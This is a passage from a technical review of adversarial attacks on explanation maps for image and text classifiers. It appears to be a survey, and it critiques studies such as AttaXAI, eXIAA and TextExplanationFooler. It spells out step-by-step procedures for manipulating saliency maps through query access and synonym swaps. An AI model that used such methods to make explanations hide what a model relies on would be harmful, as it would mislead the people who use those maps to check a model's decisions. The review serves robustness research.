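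Random noise doesn't always change explanation maps only locally. Kamath and colleagues added random signs to ImageNet pictures and tested six explanation methods on ResNet50, a deeper network. Five of the methods kept between 23% and 38% of their top pixels, with a LENS recall of 0.65 to 0.79. The lower recall values are close to chance for scattered pixels, so the evidence that the changes were local is weaker than for SqueezeNet. The sixth method, layer-wise relevance propagation, kept only 10% of its top pixels and had a recall of 0.25, which means that most of the new top pixels were more than three places away from any old one. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand attacks on its predictions, lowered the top-k intersection of the gradient maps under noise from 0.38 to 0.17, although it had made integrated gradients maps more stable on the flower images.

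Kamath and colleagues rewrote the top-k attack to target their own measure, but this made the attack worse by both the old measure and the new one. They infer that locality-sensitive attacks may need fundamentally different ideas. But one failed attack doesn't prove that a map is safe, and Dombrowski and colleagues' targeted attack, which made a dog's map look like a cat's, changed far more than a few neighbouring pixels.

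The other is a survey in which people saw a flower photograph with two maps, one from the original and one from a copy altered by noise or an attack, without knowing which was which. Kamath and colleagues count 70.37% of the answers as agreeing with their measure and 29.63% as agreeing with top-k intersection. Those percentages fit 19 and 8 answers out of 27, or the same multiple of each number. An answer counted for their measure if the person found the maps the same, preferred the perturbed one, or found them different but both relatable to the image. The last kind of answer hardly supports the view that the map hadn't changed. The published percentages also combine the results for noise and attacks.

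### When noise changes the prediction as well

A network's score can change a lot while its label stays the same, so a different map may correctly explain a different prediction rather than reveal a fault in the explanation. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) criticize robustness tests for largely ignoring such differences in the model's output.

Kiourti and colleagues demonstrate the problem by adding noise to one image many times. Uniform noise of up to 0.05 per value changed the label in about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it in 85%. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 had a similar effect to uniform noise of up to 0.05, and at a standard deviation of 0.04 only about 25 of 1,000 copies kept their label. Ghorbani and colleagues, however, report no changed labels with random signs at 8 steps, which is about as strong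 as uniform noise of up to 0.05 if the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. The image that Kiourti and colleagues chose may lie close to the boundary of its class.

An attacker can work around label changes by trying new noise patterns until one leaves the label intact. If half of all patterns change the label, this takes two attempts on average, and if 85% do, it takes about seven. But the attacker must be able to see the label, so the attack then requires some access to the model.

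Kiourti and colleagues propose to call a perturbed input similar to the original only if it is close in both pixels and score:

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\rho\quad\text{and}\quad |S(x+\delta)-S(x)|\le\tau$$

where $S$ is the raw score of the predicted class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and $\rho$ and $\tau$ are limits that the tester sets. Their robustness measure, OSR, is the average distance $\|h(x)-h(x+\delta)\|_2$ between the two maps over all such inputs. A low value means a robust method. To find the inputs, they train a separate image generator for each picture, on about 1,500 copies of that picture, and require the label to stay the same.

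The experiments compared eight explanation methods, including gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. Each dataset was used to train one good and one bad network; on the X-rays, their accuracies were 94.5% and 76.5%. Under OSR, the methods ranked in the same order on both networks. The order changed under an older measure, which looks for the largest map difference among nearby training images of the same class. For example, integrated gradients ranked last on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the bad one. SmoothGrad was second for robustness under OSR but had the lowest fidelity, meaning that the scores in its maps corresponded least well to the fall in the network's output when pixels were removed. A robust map can therefore still be uninformative.

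The stable ranking suggests that OSR depends less on how well the network was trained, but it doesn't show that OSR compares similar outputs. In the published examples, $\tau$ is 5, and lowering one class's raw score by 5 while the others stay fixed reduces the odds of that class by a factor of about 150. The training objective, as printed, even rewards the generator for lowering the score until it has fallen by $\tau$. The objection to earlier tests is still sound, and it also applies to noise controls, which should report how far the scores moved as well as whether the label stayed the same.

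OSR also distinguishes weaknesses of the explanation method from weaknesses of the network, as Ghorbani and colleagues had done before. The gradient map gives the correct slope at both the original and the perturbed image, so the fragility lies in the network. This distinction makes no difference to someone looking at the map or to someone trying to mislead that viewer.

Papers that propose new explanation methods still test them with random noise. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, draws ten random perturbations of up to 0.02 per value and reports the largest change in the normalised map relative to the size of the noise. In a similar comparison in *Playing the network backward* (2026), the largest change was 1.45 for gradient maps, 1.20 for integrated gradients and about 0.73 for SmoothGrad. This measure is called "max sensitivity", but ten draws cannot establish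 the true maximum, and *FRInGe* describes its result as a sampled approximation, not a worst-case bound. Random noise also changes a map far less than a perturbation aligned with the map's curvature, so a good result is little evidence that a method resists attacks.

### LIME and SHAP vary by themselves

Explanation methods that only query the model pose an extra problem for noise tests. LIME randomly alters the input anew on each run, so it can give different maps for the same unchanged image. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME "unstable by design" for this reason and notes that sampling also affects SHAP. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cites an experiment by Lee and others in which LIME coloured an image's superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) differently from run to run.

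The best-known noise test of these methods is by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They made three copies of an MNIST digit, added Gaussian noise to each, and explained them with several methods. The network's confidence barely changed, but the maps varied considerably, especially for LIME and for occlusion, a method that covers parts of the image and records how the score responds. The test used only one digit. They also didn't explain the unchanged digit a second time, so we can't tell how much of LIME's variation came from the added noise.

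For their larger experiments they searched for the worst case, the nearby input $x'$ that maximises

$$\frac{\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

The search used only the returned explanation maps, so it was effectively a query attack, though not called one. It used 200 maps per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. On 100 MNIST digits, LIME again did worst. In one example with a ResNet and a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a nearly indistinguishable picture with a very different gradient map, while the predicted probability fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307. But 200 queries provide very little information about a direction in a space of 150,528 input values, so the search may have done little better than picking the best of 200 random patterns.

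The ratio is a questionable measure for LIME because two runs on the same input can give different explanations. If these typically differ by $s$, the numerator stays near $s$ as $x'$ approaches $x$ while the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the ratio can grow without limit. A search for the largest ratio will then partly select runs that differ by chance. Fixing the random seed, or subtracting the variation between repeated runs, would separate this randomness from LIME's sensitivity to changes in the input.

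*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures a "seed-noise floor" for SHAP and LIME, the difference that the methods' own sampling produces on identical inputs, with 5,000 samples for each LIME explanation. It then tests the effect of recoding the data, such as sorting numbers into bands, rather than adding noise. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) also keeps the inputs unchanged and repeats the explanations, for predictions from event logs. LIME became less stable as the logged sequences grew longer, with a correlation of $-0.66$ for a neural network and $-0.16$ for boosted decision trees. Both papers confirm that tests have to control for variation from LIME's sampling, but neither can show how much variation input noise adds.

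An earlier paper, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), tested explanations of logistic regression and naive Bayes models on tabular data, using three noisy copies of each row. SHAP was the most robust by the ratio above. LIME appeared the least robust overall, although its explanations were also the most accurate. The noise came from a standard normal distribution. If the columns were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, a typical change was as large as the normal difference between rows, so it would have been perceptible.

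The idea behind LIME isn't inherently fragile. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for C-LIME, a variant for continuous inputs, the ratio can't exceed a constant. The constant grows with the model's steepest gradient, shrinks as the sampling noise widens, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. The theorem treats the map as a fixed function of the input, so the bound doesn't include any additional differences between runs.

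### Disorder without control

Kamath and colleagues worked only with images, and their tolerance for small shifts makes sense only where neighbouring features mean nearly the same thing. In a table of loan applications, the column next to "income" might be "age", and if the top score moves from one to the other, the applicant gets a different reason for the refusal. Even in images, a shift of three pixels may move the top score from a small lesion to the healthy tissue beside it. Ghorbani and colleagues warned in 2017 that the scores of individual features, or small groups of them, can be sensitive even to random perturbation. For users who read maps at that level, the low top-k figures describe the problem fairly, even without an attacker. Users who only want to know whether the network relied on the dog or the grass have less reason to worry about noise.

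An attacker can therefore use noise to disorder a map, mostly among neighbouring pixels, without knowing anything about the model. None of these experiments used noise to produce a map chosen beforehand or to move the emphasis to a chosen part of the picture. Trying many noise patterns and keeping the best is unlikely to achieve either, because the best of 10,000 random draws lies only about four standard deviations from the average. In the two-unit example of the previous section, noise moved the input to the unit $u$ with a standard deviation of about 0.03, but switching that unit off took a move of 11. The attacker would also have to see all 10,000 maps to know which one to keep.

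## Experiments in which the attacker sees only scores and maps

An attacker needs feedback to steer an explanation map rather than just disorder it, and a service that returns class scores and a map with every answer provides that feedback. The attacks below use it differently. AttaXAI sends tens of thousands of trial images and adjusts the image in whatever direction brings its map closer to a chosen one. eXIAA requests one map from the target model, blends part of a second photograph into the image, and doesn't check the result.

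### A search towards a chosen map

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues released AttaXAI as a preprint in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2023. It has the same aim as the targeted white-box attack of Dombrowski and colleagues and nearly the same loss, a weighted sum of the squared distance to the chosen map and the squared change in the outputs. The target returns both the map and the outputs, so the attacker can calculate the loss of any image after one query. The missing piece is the direction in which to change the pixels. AttaXAI estimates it with an evolution strategy, a search that tries random variations and shifts towards the better ones. Each round has five steps:

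1. Draw a set of noise patterns from a normal distribution and add each one to the current image.
2. Send these images to the target and collect the scores and maps.
3. Calculate the loss of each image.
4. Multiply each noise pattern by its loss and average the products. The average points roughly in the direction in which the loss rises.
5. Move the current image the opposite way, adjust the strength of the noise by a similar calculation, and shrink the step size by 0.1%.

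An image with two pixels shows why the fourth step works. Suppose that the attacker tries four patterns and gets these losses:

| Change to pixels 1 and 2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 5 |
| +1, −1 | 9 |
| −1, +1 | 3 |
| −1, −1 | 7 |

The weighted average is $(5+9-3-7)/4=1$ for the first pixel and $(5-9+3-7)/4=-2$ for the second. Raising the first pixel therefore increases the loss, and raising the second reduces it twice as fast. The attack darkens the first pixel a little and brightens the second by twice as much.

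These four patterns balance exactly, but random ones don't, so every real step contains some error. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also tried Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the random values more evenly, but it did not affect how much the image changed.

The experiments covered VGG16 and MobileNet on CIFAR-100, a set of 32 by 32 photographs in 100 classes, and VGG16 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet. The explanation methods were gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. For each combination, the attack was run on 100 random pairs of images. It used 50,000 queries to alter one image in each pair, with the other image's map as the goal.

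Every altered image kept its label. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues print examples for all four networks and all five methods, and describe the manipulated maps as essentially identical to the chosen ones. These examples are the strongest evidence in the study. They show that, for at least some images, an attacker without gradients can do what Dombrowski and colleagues did using gradients.

### How close the maps came

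The averages are harder to interpret. The table gives the mean losses after 10,000 and 50,000 queries.

| Network and data | Map loss | Output loss | Image loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ → $8.2\times10^{-7}$ | $3.6\times10^{-4}$ → $4.1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.010 → 0.034 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ → $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | $7.4\times10^{-5}$ → $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.010 → 0.034 |
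| VGG16, ImageNet | $1.2\times10^{-9}$ → $7.9\times10^{-10}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ → $5.6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.010 → 0.033 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ → $5.6\times10^{-10}$ | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ → $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | 0.010 → 0.033 |

(The published value for the last image loss is $3.3\times10^{-7}$. Since the loss at 40,000 queries was 0.027, the exponent is almost certainly a misprint.)

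With five times as many queries, the map loss fell by only 25 to 34%. In many runs it stopped falling after about 25,000 queries. The table gives no value for zero queries, so we can't tell whether most of the gain came before its first entry or the attack never gained much on average.

Whether a loss of $7.9\times10^{-10}$ is small depends on the scale of the maps, which Vitrack Tamam and colleagues don't state. If each map's scores add up to 1, a map of 224 by 224 pixels has an average score of $1/50{,}176$, or about $2.0\times10^{-5}$. The square root of the loss is $2.8\times10^{-5}$, so the typical error at a pixel would be 1.4 times the average score. The same calculation for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 gives 0.9 times the average score. These ratios are similar even though the losses differ by a factor of a thousand, which suggests that the assumed scale is right. Errors of this size could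 still be small next to the peaks of a map with a few very bright pixels, but they would be large in a map with evenly spread scores.

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance doesn't always make an attack more "convincing", and they call for a better measure. Squared distance can mislead badly, as the row of 60 pixels from the previous section shows. If the target map has a score of 30 at every third pixel from 2 to 29, a copy shifted by one pixel has a mean squared error of 300, although any viewer would accept it as the same map. A uniform map with a score of 5 highlights nothing, but its error is only 125. An attack can therefore reduce its loss by blurring the original map without making it look like the target map. The printed examples show that AttaXAI can do better, but the averages don't show how often it does.

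The same problem affects the ranking of explanation methods. Gradient maps had the lowest losses, and on VGG16 with ImageNet the loss for guided backpropagation was about ten times as high as for the others. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation is the most robust of the five. But methods whose maps have sharper peaks produce larger squared distances between any two maps, manipulated or not. A fair comparison would require dividing each loss by its value before the attack. Guided backpropagation was also among the easiest to manipulate on Inception-v3, so the conclusion doesn't hold for all the networks in the study. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also found MobileNet harder to attack than VGG16 and suspect that the reason is VGG16's larger number of parameters, but comparing two networks isn't enough to establish that.

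### What the search did to the image

An attack on an explanation map is useful only if the viewer doesn't notice that the image was altered. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues list closeness to the original image as one of three requirements, but their loss function has no term for it. Only the step size and the number of queries limit the change. The image loss more than tripled during the search in every setting.

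Whether a loss of 0.033 is visible again depends on a scale that they don't give. The value is almost the same for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values, so it is probably an average over the values and not a sum. There are then two plausible readings:

| Scale of the pixel values | Typical change at 10,000 queries | Typical change at 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
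| 0 to 1 | 26 steps of 255 | 46 steps of 255 |
| Rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, as ImageNet networks usually require | 6 steps of 255 | 10 steps of 255 |

A random change of 46 steps would make a photograph obviously grainy, but the altered images are described as virtually identical to the originals, so the second reading is more likely. Even under that reading, the typical change after 50,000 queries exceeds the 8 steps that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed as a maximum.

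Sign noise of 8 steps displaced about 70% of the top pixels on SqueezeNet, so a perturbation as large as AttaXAI's would probably disturb the original map whatever its direction. A noise control would show how much of the fall in the average loss comes from the search, but Vitrack Tamam and colleagues report none. Noise alone couldn't explain a close match with a chosen map, because it isn't directed towards one.

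Much of the change to the image may be wasted. The formula from the theory section gives a cosine of 0.50 between the estimated and true directions when 50,000 queries are used to estimate a single direction in 150,528 dimensions. Three quarters of the squared length of such a perturbation is then random error that doesn't help the attacker. For a CIFAR-100 image, which has 3,072 values, the same number of queries would give a cosine of 0.97.

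This explanation only partly fits the image losses. If a search moves steadily in one direction, the squared distance from the start grows with the square of the number of steps, so five times as many queries give up to 25 times the image loss (somewhat less here, because the steps shrink). In a random walk, they give at most five times the loss. The actual increase was about 3.3-fold, which looks like a random walk, but the loss grew just as slowly on CIFAR-100, where the estimates should have been good. Perhaps the best direction kept changing, or the search had already come as close as it could and kept moving with no consistent direction. In either case, an attacker would do well to stop early. At 10,000 queries, the map loss on ImageNet was at most 50% higher than at the end, and the squared change to the image was less than a third as large.

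AttaXAI also uses very little of the information it receives, reducing the tens of thousands of scores in each ImageNet map to one distance. As the theory section explained, an attacker who received raw, signed gradients could extract a direction from two maps per step. AttaXAI's search is slower but doesn't need such precise information, and it would work the same way with maps of absolute values. In principle it also works with LIME and Grad-CAM, although neither was among the five methods tested.

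### Circles instead of pixels

LIME and Grad-CAM are hard to attack by changing each pixel separately, because their maps are coarse. In a ResNet-18 with images of 224 by 224 pixels, Grad-CAM starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. If an attacker adds independent noise of 8 steps to 1,024 pixels, their average brightness changes by only $8/\sqrt{1024}=0.25$ steps. Much of the noise therefore cancels before it can affect a cell, though some remains because the network also responds to edges and texture. LIME gives one score to each superpixel, so noise cancels in a similar way. LIME also samples randomly, and the variation between runs may hide a small improvement in the loss.

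In *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025) criticise pixel-level query attacks on these grounds and for needing too many queries. They instead lay semi-transparent coloured circles over the image and use an evolution strategy to adjust them. A circle changes all the pixels beneath it together. If it mixes in 10% of a colour that is 80 steps brighter than the picture, the average brightness of a covered cell rises by the full 8 steps. Small circles can also produce fine detail, so the attack can adapt to both coarse and fine maps.

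Using circles also reduces how many numbers the attacker must search over. A circle can be described by seven numbers: two for position, one for radius, three for colour and one for opacity. A hundred circles therefore take 700 numbers, compared with 150,528 for all the pixels. With 5,000 queries, the formula for the quality of an estimated direction gives a cosine of 0.94 for the circles and 0.18 for the pixels. This comparison somewhat overstates the circles' advantage, because the formula assumes that the loss responds evenly to each number, but moving a circle off the edge of an object can change the loss abruptly. As in any search over fewer numbers, the best perturbation the attacker can find may also be weaker.

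The idea came from attacks on predictions. *Art-Attack* (2022) changed a classifier's label by overlapping transparent shapes, a technique from computer-generated art. Of the shapes and quantities tested, many circles worked best. The attack succeeded more often and with fewer queries than other attacks from the literature. *Art-Attack* left large ImageNet pictures for future work.

Williams and colleagues tested the circles against explanation maps on medical and natural images, and report that the circles outperformed the best existing methods. The tests included LIME and Grad-CAM, which produce coarser maps than the methods AttaXAI had covered, all of which score individual pixels. A coarse map is therefore probably not safe from an attacker who can only send queries.

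How much an attacker gains in practice also depends on whether viewers notice the change. A disc has an outline, so people may notice it sooner than scattered noise with the same average change per pixel. Limits on perturbation size work well enough for comparing noise-like attacks with each other, but they are a poor guide for comparing discs with noise. A proper comparison would require showing people both kinds of altered image.

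### Looking for the worst case

The owner of a model can use the same kind of search as a test. *SAFARI* (2022) uses a genetic algorithm to evaluate the worst-case robustness of an explanation method. The algorithm keeps a population of perturbed images, discards those with low scores, combines parts of the better ones, adds random changes and repeats. It needs no derivatives. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already looked for the worst nearby input in 2018.

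One search is the untargeted manipulation described in the first section, which looks for the largest change in the map that leaves the label unchanged. The other looks for the smallest change in the map among perturbed images that the network misclassifies. This second search represents an attacker who wants a wrong label to come with a familiar explanation, so that a person who checks the map has no reason to be suspicious.

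*SAFARI* offers two ways to measure the distance $D$ between two maps: the mean squared error, or one divided by a similarity score. The score can be the ordinary (Pearson) correlation or SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure within small windows. A correlation of 0.5 gives a $D$ of 2, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 10. Dividing stretches the scale for maps that have little in common, where a small difference in correlation hardly matters to a viewer. It also makes an unrelated map the worst outcome. A map with all its highlights and dark areas swapped has a correlation of −1, so its $D$ is lower than an unrelated map's, with or without the minus sign, even though the swapped map could well be more harmful for a doctor.

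A genetic algorithm's search also gets harder as the number of pixels grows, because it has to find a good combination of pixel changes by trial, and it may not find the best one. A large $D$ proves that an explanation method has a weakness near that image, but a small $D$ shows only that this search failed. A white-box attack on the same image might still succeed, so an owner who has the gradients should also test with them.

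### One blend instead of a search

Pesce and colleagues gave up both the search and the chosen map. Their attack, eXIAA, exploits the class that the network finds second most likely. Suppose that the network calls a photograph a dog and considers "cat" the next best label. The attacker then takes these steps:

1. Among the available cat pictures, find the one that the network classifies as a cat with the highest confidence.
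2. Request the explanation map of this cat picture and select the values with the highest positive scores. (Each pixel has three values, one per colour channel.)
3. At the selected places, mix the cat picture into the dog picture with a weight $\alpha$, and leave the rest alone.

In symbols, a selected value $x_i$ of the dog picture becomes

$$x'_i=(1-\alpha)\,x_i+\alpha\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the value at the same place in the cat picture. With $\alpha=0.06$, a value of 200 that meets a value of 100 becomes 194. No value can change by more than 6% of the brightness range, about 15 steps of 255, and most change by less.

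The blending takes one step, as Pesce and colleagues say of the attack, but finding the most confident cat requires the target's scores for every candidate. For a pool of 50 pictures in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that comes to 50,000 queries, as many as AttaXAI uses on one image. The attacker can make these queries once and reuse the scores, so each attack then takes one query for the scores of the dog picture and one map of the cat picture.

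The attacker never needs the map of the dog picture, before or after the attack. A service that explains only the attacker's own uploads would reveal enough for the attacker to alter a picture that somebody else will submit. But without that map, the attacker doesn't know whether the attack worked. An attacker who does see the result could try several weights and cat pictures, keep the best, and probably do better than the method's reported averages.

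Pesce and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and ViT-B16, a transformer that divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, on pictures from 500 ImageNet classes, with three attack images for each. They computed the maps with the absolute value of the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over many reference inputs. They tried five weights from 0.03 to 0.15 and selected between 1% and 80% of the positively scored values.

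Some evidence supports the choice of the second most likely class. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, pictures from that class changed the maps at least as much as pictures from the other classes did on average. Pictures with high confidence also worked better than those ranked around 100th in their class. The choice of values has less support. Pesce and colleagues don't report the simple test of blending in the same cat picture at random places. Any part of a suitable cat picture might work, in which case the attack wouldn't need the target's maps.

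### What the percentages mean

The percentages are the L1 change from the first section. Two maps with equal totals and no overlap differ by 200% on this measure, but unrelated maps usually overlap and so differ by less. If the scores in two positive maps are independent and follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the expected change is 100%. For maps with positive and negative scores, such as those of DeepLIFT SHAP, independent normal scores give 141%. A change of 50% is therefore a third to a half of what these unrelated maps would give. Changes far above these levels need another explanation. On ViT-B16, the strongest setting changed the gradient maps by 154%. An unrelated map with exponential scores would differ by this much if its total were also about 1.8 times the original's. Some of the effect on ViT-B16 may therefore come from a general rise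 in the scores, and a heatmap scaled to its own maximum would not show such a rise.

### Against noise

Unlike Vitrack Tamam and colleagues, Pesce and colleagues compared their attack with noise throughout. They added Gaussian noise to the same pictures and list the results for each weight and each share of selected values. These are the changes in DeepLIFT SHAP maps at a weight of 0.06:

| Positive values selected | ResNet-18: attack | ResNet-18: noise | ViT-B16: attack | ViT-B16: noise |
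|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.8% | 21.8% | 45.4% | 21.6% |
| 5% | 39.8% | 41.2% | 87.1% | 43.0% |
| 10% | 52.8% | 49.9% | 109.3% | 56.3% |
| 40% | 79.5% | 66.0% | 144.3% | 82.1% |

On ViT-B16, the attack changed the maps about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, it was barely better than noise at 10% and worse at 1% and 5%, which Pesce and colleagues consider the most relevant settings because they alter the least. The attack did somewhat better on ResNet-18's gradient maps, with 34.0% against 30.3% at the lowest setting.

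Pesce and colleagues conclude that their method significantly outperforms the baseline at equal weights. That comparison is fair only if the two perturbations are equally strong, and they don't explain how they chose the strength of the noise. The results suggest that it wasn't matched to the attack. At a weight of 0.06 and a share of 10%, noise changed ResNet-18's confidence by an average of 0.93 percentage points whichever explanation method was under test, so its strength probably depended only on the weight and the share. The attack must have altered different numbers of values for different methods, because it selects only from positive scores, and a map of absolute values has about twice as many of those as a map in which half the scores are negative. In every setting, the attack also changed the confidence more than the noise did, and its SSIM between the original and the altered picture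 was slightly lower.

The attack is meant to leave the prediction unchanged, so one can instead measure how much the map changes for a given change in confidence. The published tables contain enough settings for a rough estimate. The next table compares the attack, at a weight of 0.06 and a share of 10%, with a noise setting that changed the confidence by a similar amount or less.

| Network and method | Attack: map change (confidence change) | Noise: map change (confidence change) |
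|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 61.3% (2.50) | 68.1% (2.50) |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 57.5% (2.34) | 75.6% (2.15) |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% (2.33) | 69.9% (2.16) |
| ViT-B16, gradient | 75.4% (1.76) | 75.0% (1.72) |
| ViT-B16, integrated gradients | 62.4% (2.64) | 73.8% (2.01) |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% (2.41) | 116.0% (2.39) |

Noise now does better than the attack in five of the six cases and equally well in the other. The attack does better in some settings on ViT-B16 where it alters most of the positive values. With 80% of them selected and a weight of 0.06, the attack changed the gradient maps by 105.1% with a 2.87-point change in confidence, while noise changed them by 91.2% with a 2.74-point change.

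This comparison has its own weakness. The noise settings for ViT-B16 have weights of 0.12 to 0.15, and noise that strong may be easier to see than the attack. If the two were equally visible, eXIAA may well be the better choice against a transformer. But on ResNet-18, the figures give little reason to use eXIAA instead of noise.

Pesce and colleagues report that the average change in confidence stayed below 5 points in most settings, but they do not report how many pictures kept their label. The average could be this small even if a few labels changed. The attacker can use one more query to check whether a picture kept its label.

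AttaXAI and eXIAA are hard to compare because their goals, measures and networks all differ. The table lists what each of the four methods needs and what its results support.

| Method | What the target returns | Queries or search | Goal | Networks, noise control and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttaXAI (Vitrack Tamam and colleagues) | Scores and maps | 50,000 queries per image | A chosen map | VGG16, MobileNet and Inception-v3; no noise control; all labels kept, close matches in the printed examples, modest gains in average loss after 10,000 queries |
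| Circle attack (Williams and colleagues) | Outputs and maps, no gradients | Evolution strategy over circles | Changed maps for coarse and fine methods | Medical and natural images; better than earlier attacks by their own account |
| *SAFARI* | Labels and maps | Genetic algorithm | The largest map change with the label kept | A test procedure; any change it finds is a lower bound on the worst case |
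| eXIAA (Pesce and colleagues) | Scores and maps | A reusable pool of scored images, then two queries per image | A different map | ResNet-18 and ViT-B16; Gaussian noise control; about twice the effect of noise on ViT-B16 at equal weight, little or no advantage on ResNet-18 |

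## Experiments on transfer from one network to another

An attacker who cannot query the target can still try a transfer attack with a substitute model. The query attacks in the previous section do not show whether this works, because Vitrack Tamam and colleagues queried every network they attacked, and Pesce and colleagues built a new perturbation for each network.

### Four things called transfer

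Researchers call four different experiments "transfer". They differ in what changes between building the perturbation and testing it:

- *The network.* The attacker builds the perturbation on VGG16, for example, and the tester computes the map on a vision transformer.
- *The explanation method.* The network stays the same, but the tester tries an attack on the gradient map against integrated gradients.
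- *The input.* The attacker builds one universal perturbation from some images and adds it to others.
- *The layer.* Some explanation methods read the activations of a hidden layer, so the tester can try an attack built for one layer on another layer of the same network.

Of the four experiments, only the one that changes the network tests whether an attack works without access to the target's architecture and weights. The other three vary things an outsider may also not know, such as which explanation method the owner uses or which picture somebody will upload. An attack could succeed in all three and still fail on a second network.

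### What a sound test needs

A good transfer experiment fills in a table with one row for each network used to build perturbations and one column for each network that produces the maps. The diagonal holds white-box attacks, and the other cells hold transfer attacks. Two networks often give different maps of the same unperturbed image, so the tester should compare each map of a perturbed image with the same network's map of the original.

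The label has to stay the same on the target, but an attack usually guarantees this only on the substitute, where the attacker can check it. The tester should also start from inputs to which both networks give the same label.

The experiment also needs a noise control on the target. Let $N$ be the change in the target's map under noise of the same size, $W$ the change under a white-box attack on the target, and $T$ the change under the transferred perturbation. The share of the attack's advantage over noise that survives the move is

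$$\frac{T-N}{W-N}$$

Suppose that noise displaces 70% of the top pixels, the white-box attack 95% and the transferred perturbation 75%. Then only $(75-70)/(95-70)=20\%$ of the white-box attack's advantage over noise survives the transfer. A paper that reported only the 75% would make the transferred attack seem highly effective.

### Word substitutions on unfamiliar text classifiers

The most direct experiment with a good control uses text. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, changed the scores that explanation maps give to words by replacing some of the words with synonyms. Their attack, TextExplanationFooler, works on the source network as a query attack, using only returned scores and maps:

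1. Blank out each word in turn and measure how far the map moves.
2. Sort the words by this distance, and skip function words such as "the".
3. For the next word on the list, look up 15 synonyms in a collection of word vectors, and drop those that are a different part of speech.
4. Try each remaining synonym. Among those that leave the label alone, keep the one that takes the map furthest from the original, if it goes further than the text so far.
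5. Stop when the share of replaced words passes a limit, which was at most 40% in the experiments.

The distance between two maps is $(1-r)/2$, where $r$ is their Pearson correlation. It is 0 when the maps are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly anticorrelated.

The search is cheap compared with attacks on images. It needs one query to blank out a word and at most 15 to try its synonyms. News items in the AG's News collection have 45 words on average, so an attack takes at most about 720 queries, whereas AttaXAI used 50,000 for one image. (The blanking step replaces a word's vector with zeros, which a service that accepts only text would not allow. An outsider would have to delete the word or put in a placeholder.)

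In one news item about Romania offering the United States a military base, the attack replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", "location" with "places" and "romania" with "rumania". The correlation between the old and new integrated gradients maps was −0.07, while the confidence in the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. Swapping one politician for another changes the meaning of the text, so a reader could notice the attack, and some change in the map is reasonable.

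Ivankay and colleagues trained six classifiers on five collections of news and reviews. The classifiers were a convolutional network (CNN), two recurrent networks (LSTMs, one with an attention layer) and the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The explanation methods were the gradient, integrated gradients and attention (the weights a network uses to combine the words). As a control, they used an attack that picked words and synonyms at random but followed the same rule about parts of speech.

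The transfer test used substitutions made for one combination of network and explanation method and measured the change in another combination's maps. These substitutions lowered the correlation more than random ones did, in some cases by about 0.4 more when about 10% of the words were replaced. They lowered it much less than substitutions made for the target combination itself.

The published plots in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* cover eight transfers, which mix two of the four meanings:

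| What changed | Source → target |
|---|---|
| Network only | LSTM → LSTM with attention (film reviews); LSTM → CNN (news); LSTM with attention → CNN (Yelp reviews); integrated gradients throughout |
| Explanation method only | Gradient → integrated gradients and attention → integrated gradients, on the LSTM with attention (film reviews); gradient → integrated gradients, on the CNN (Yelp reviews) |
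| Both | Attention in BERT → integrated gradients in the CNN (news and Yelp reviews) |

Ivankay and colleagues don't say which pair produced the gain of 0.4, so it may come from changing the explanation method on a single network. The transfers from BERT to the CNN are the best evidence that an attacker can succeed without access to the target's gradients or architecture, because a transformer and a small convolutional network have little in common and the explanation methods differ too.

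There is also no count of how many labels stayed the same on the target networks. This matters most for the Yelp reviews, where the networks chose among five ratings with 49% to 68% accuracy. Networks that are wrong so often must disagree on many reviews, and a synonym that leaves the label unchanged on one network may change it on another. The random attack only partly controls for this, because transferred substitutions may change more labels than random ones.

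Even if labels had stayed the same, success with words would not guarantee success with pixels. Replacing a word is a large change for every classifier. If "good" carried much of the score in a review and the attacker replaces it with "decent", most classifiers will probably shift some of the score elsewhere. An imperceptible change to an image combines thousands of tiny changes in a direction that works on one network, and a second network may respond to a different direction.

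### A fixed list of replacements

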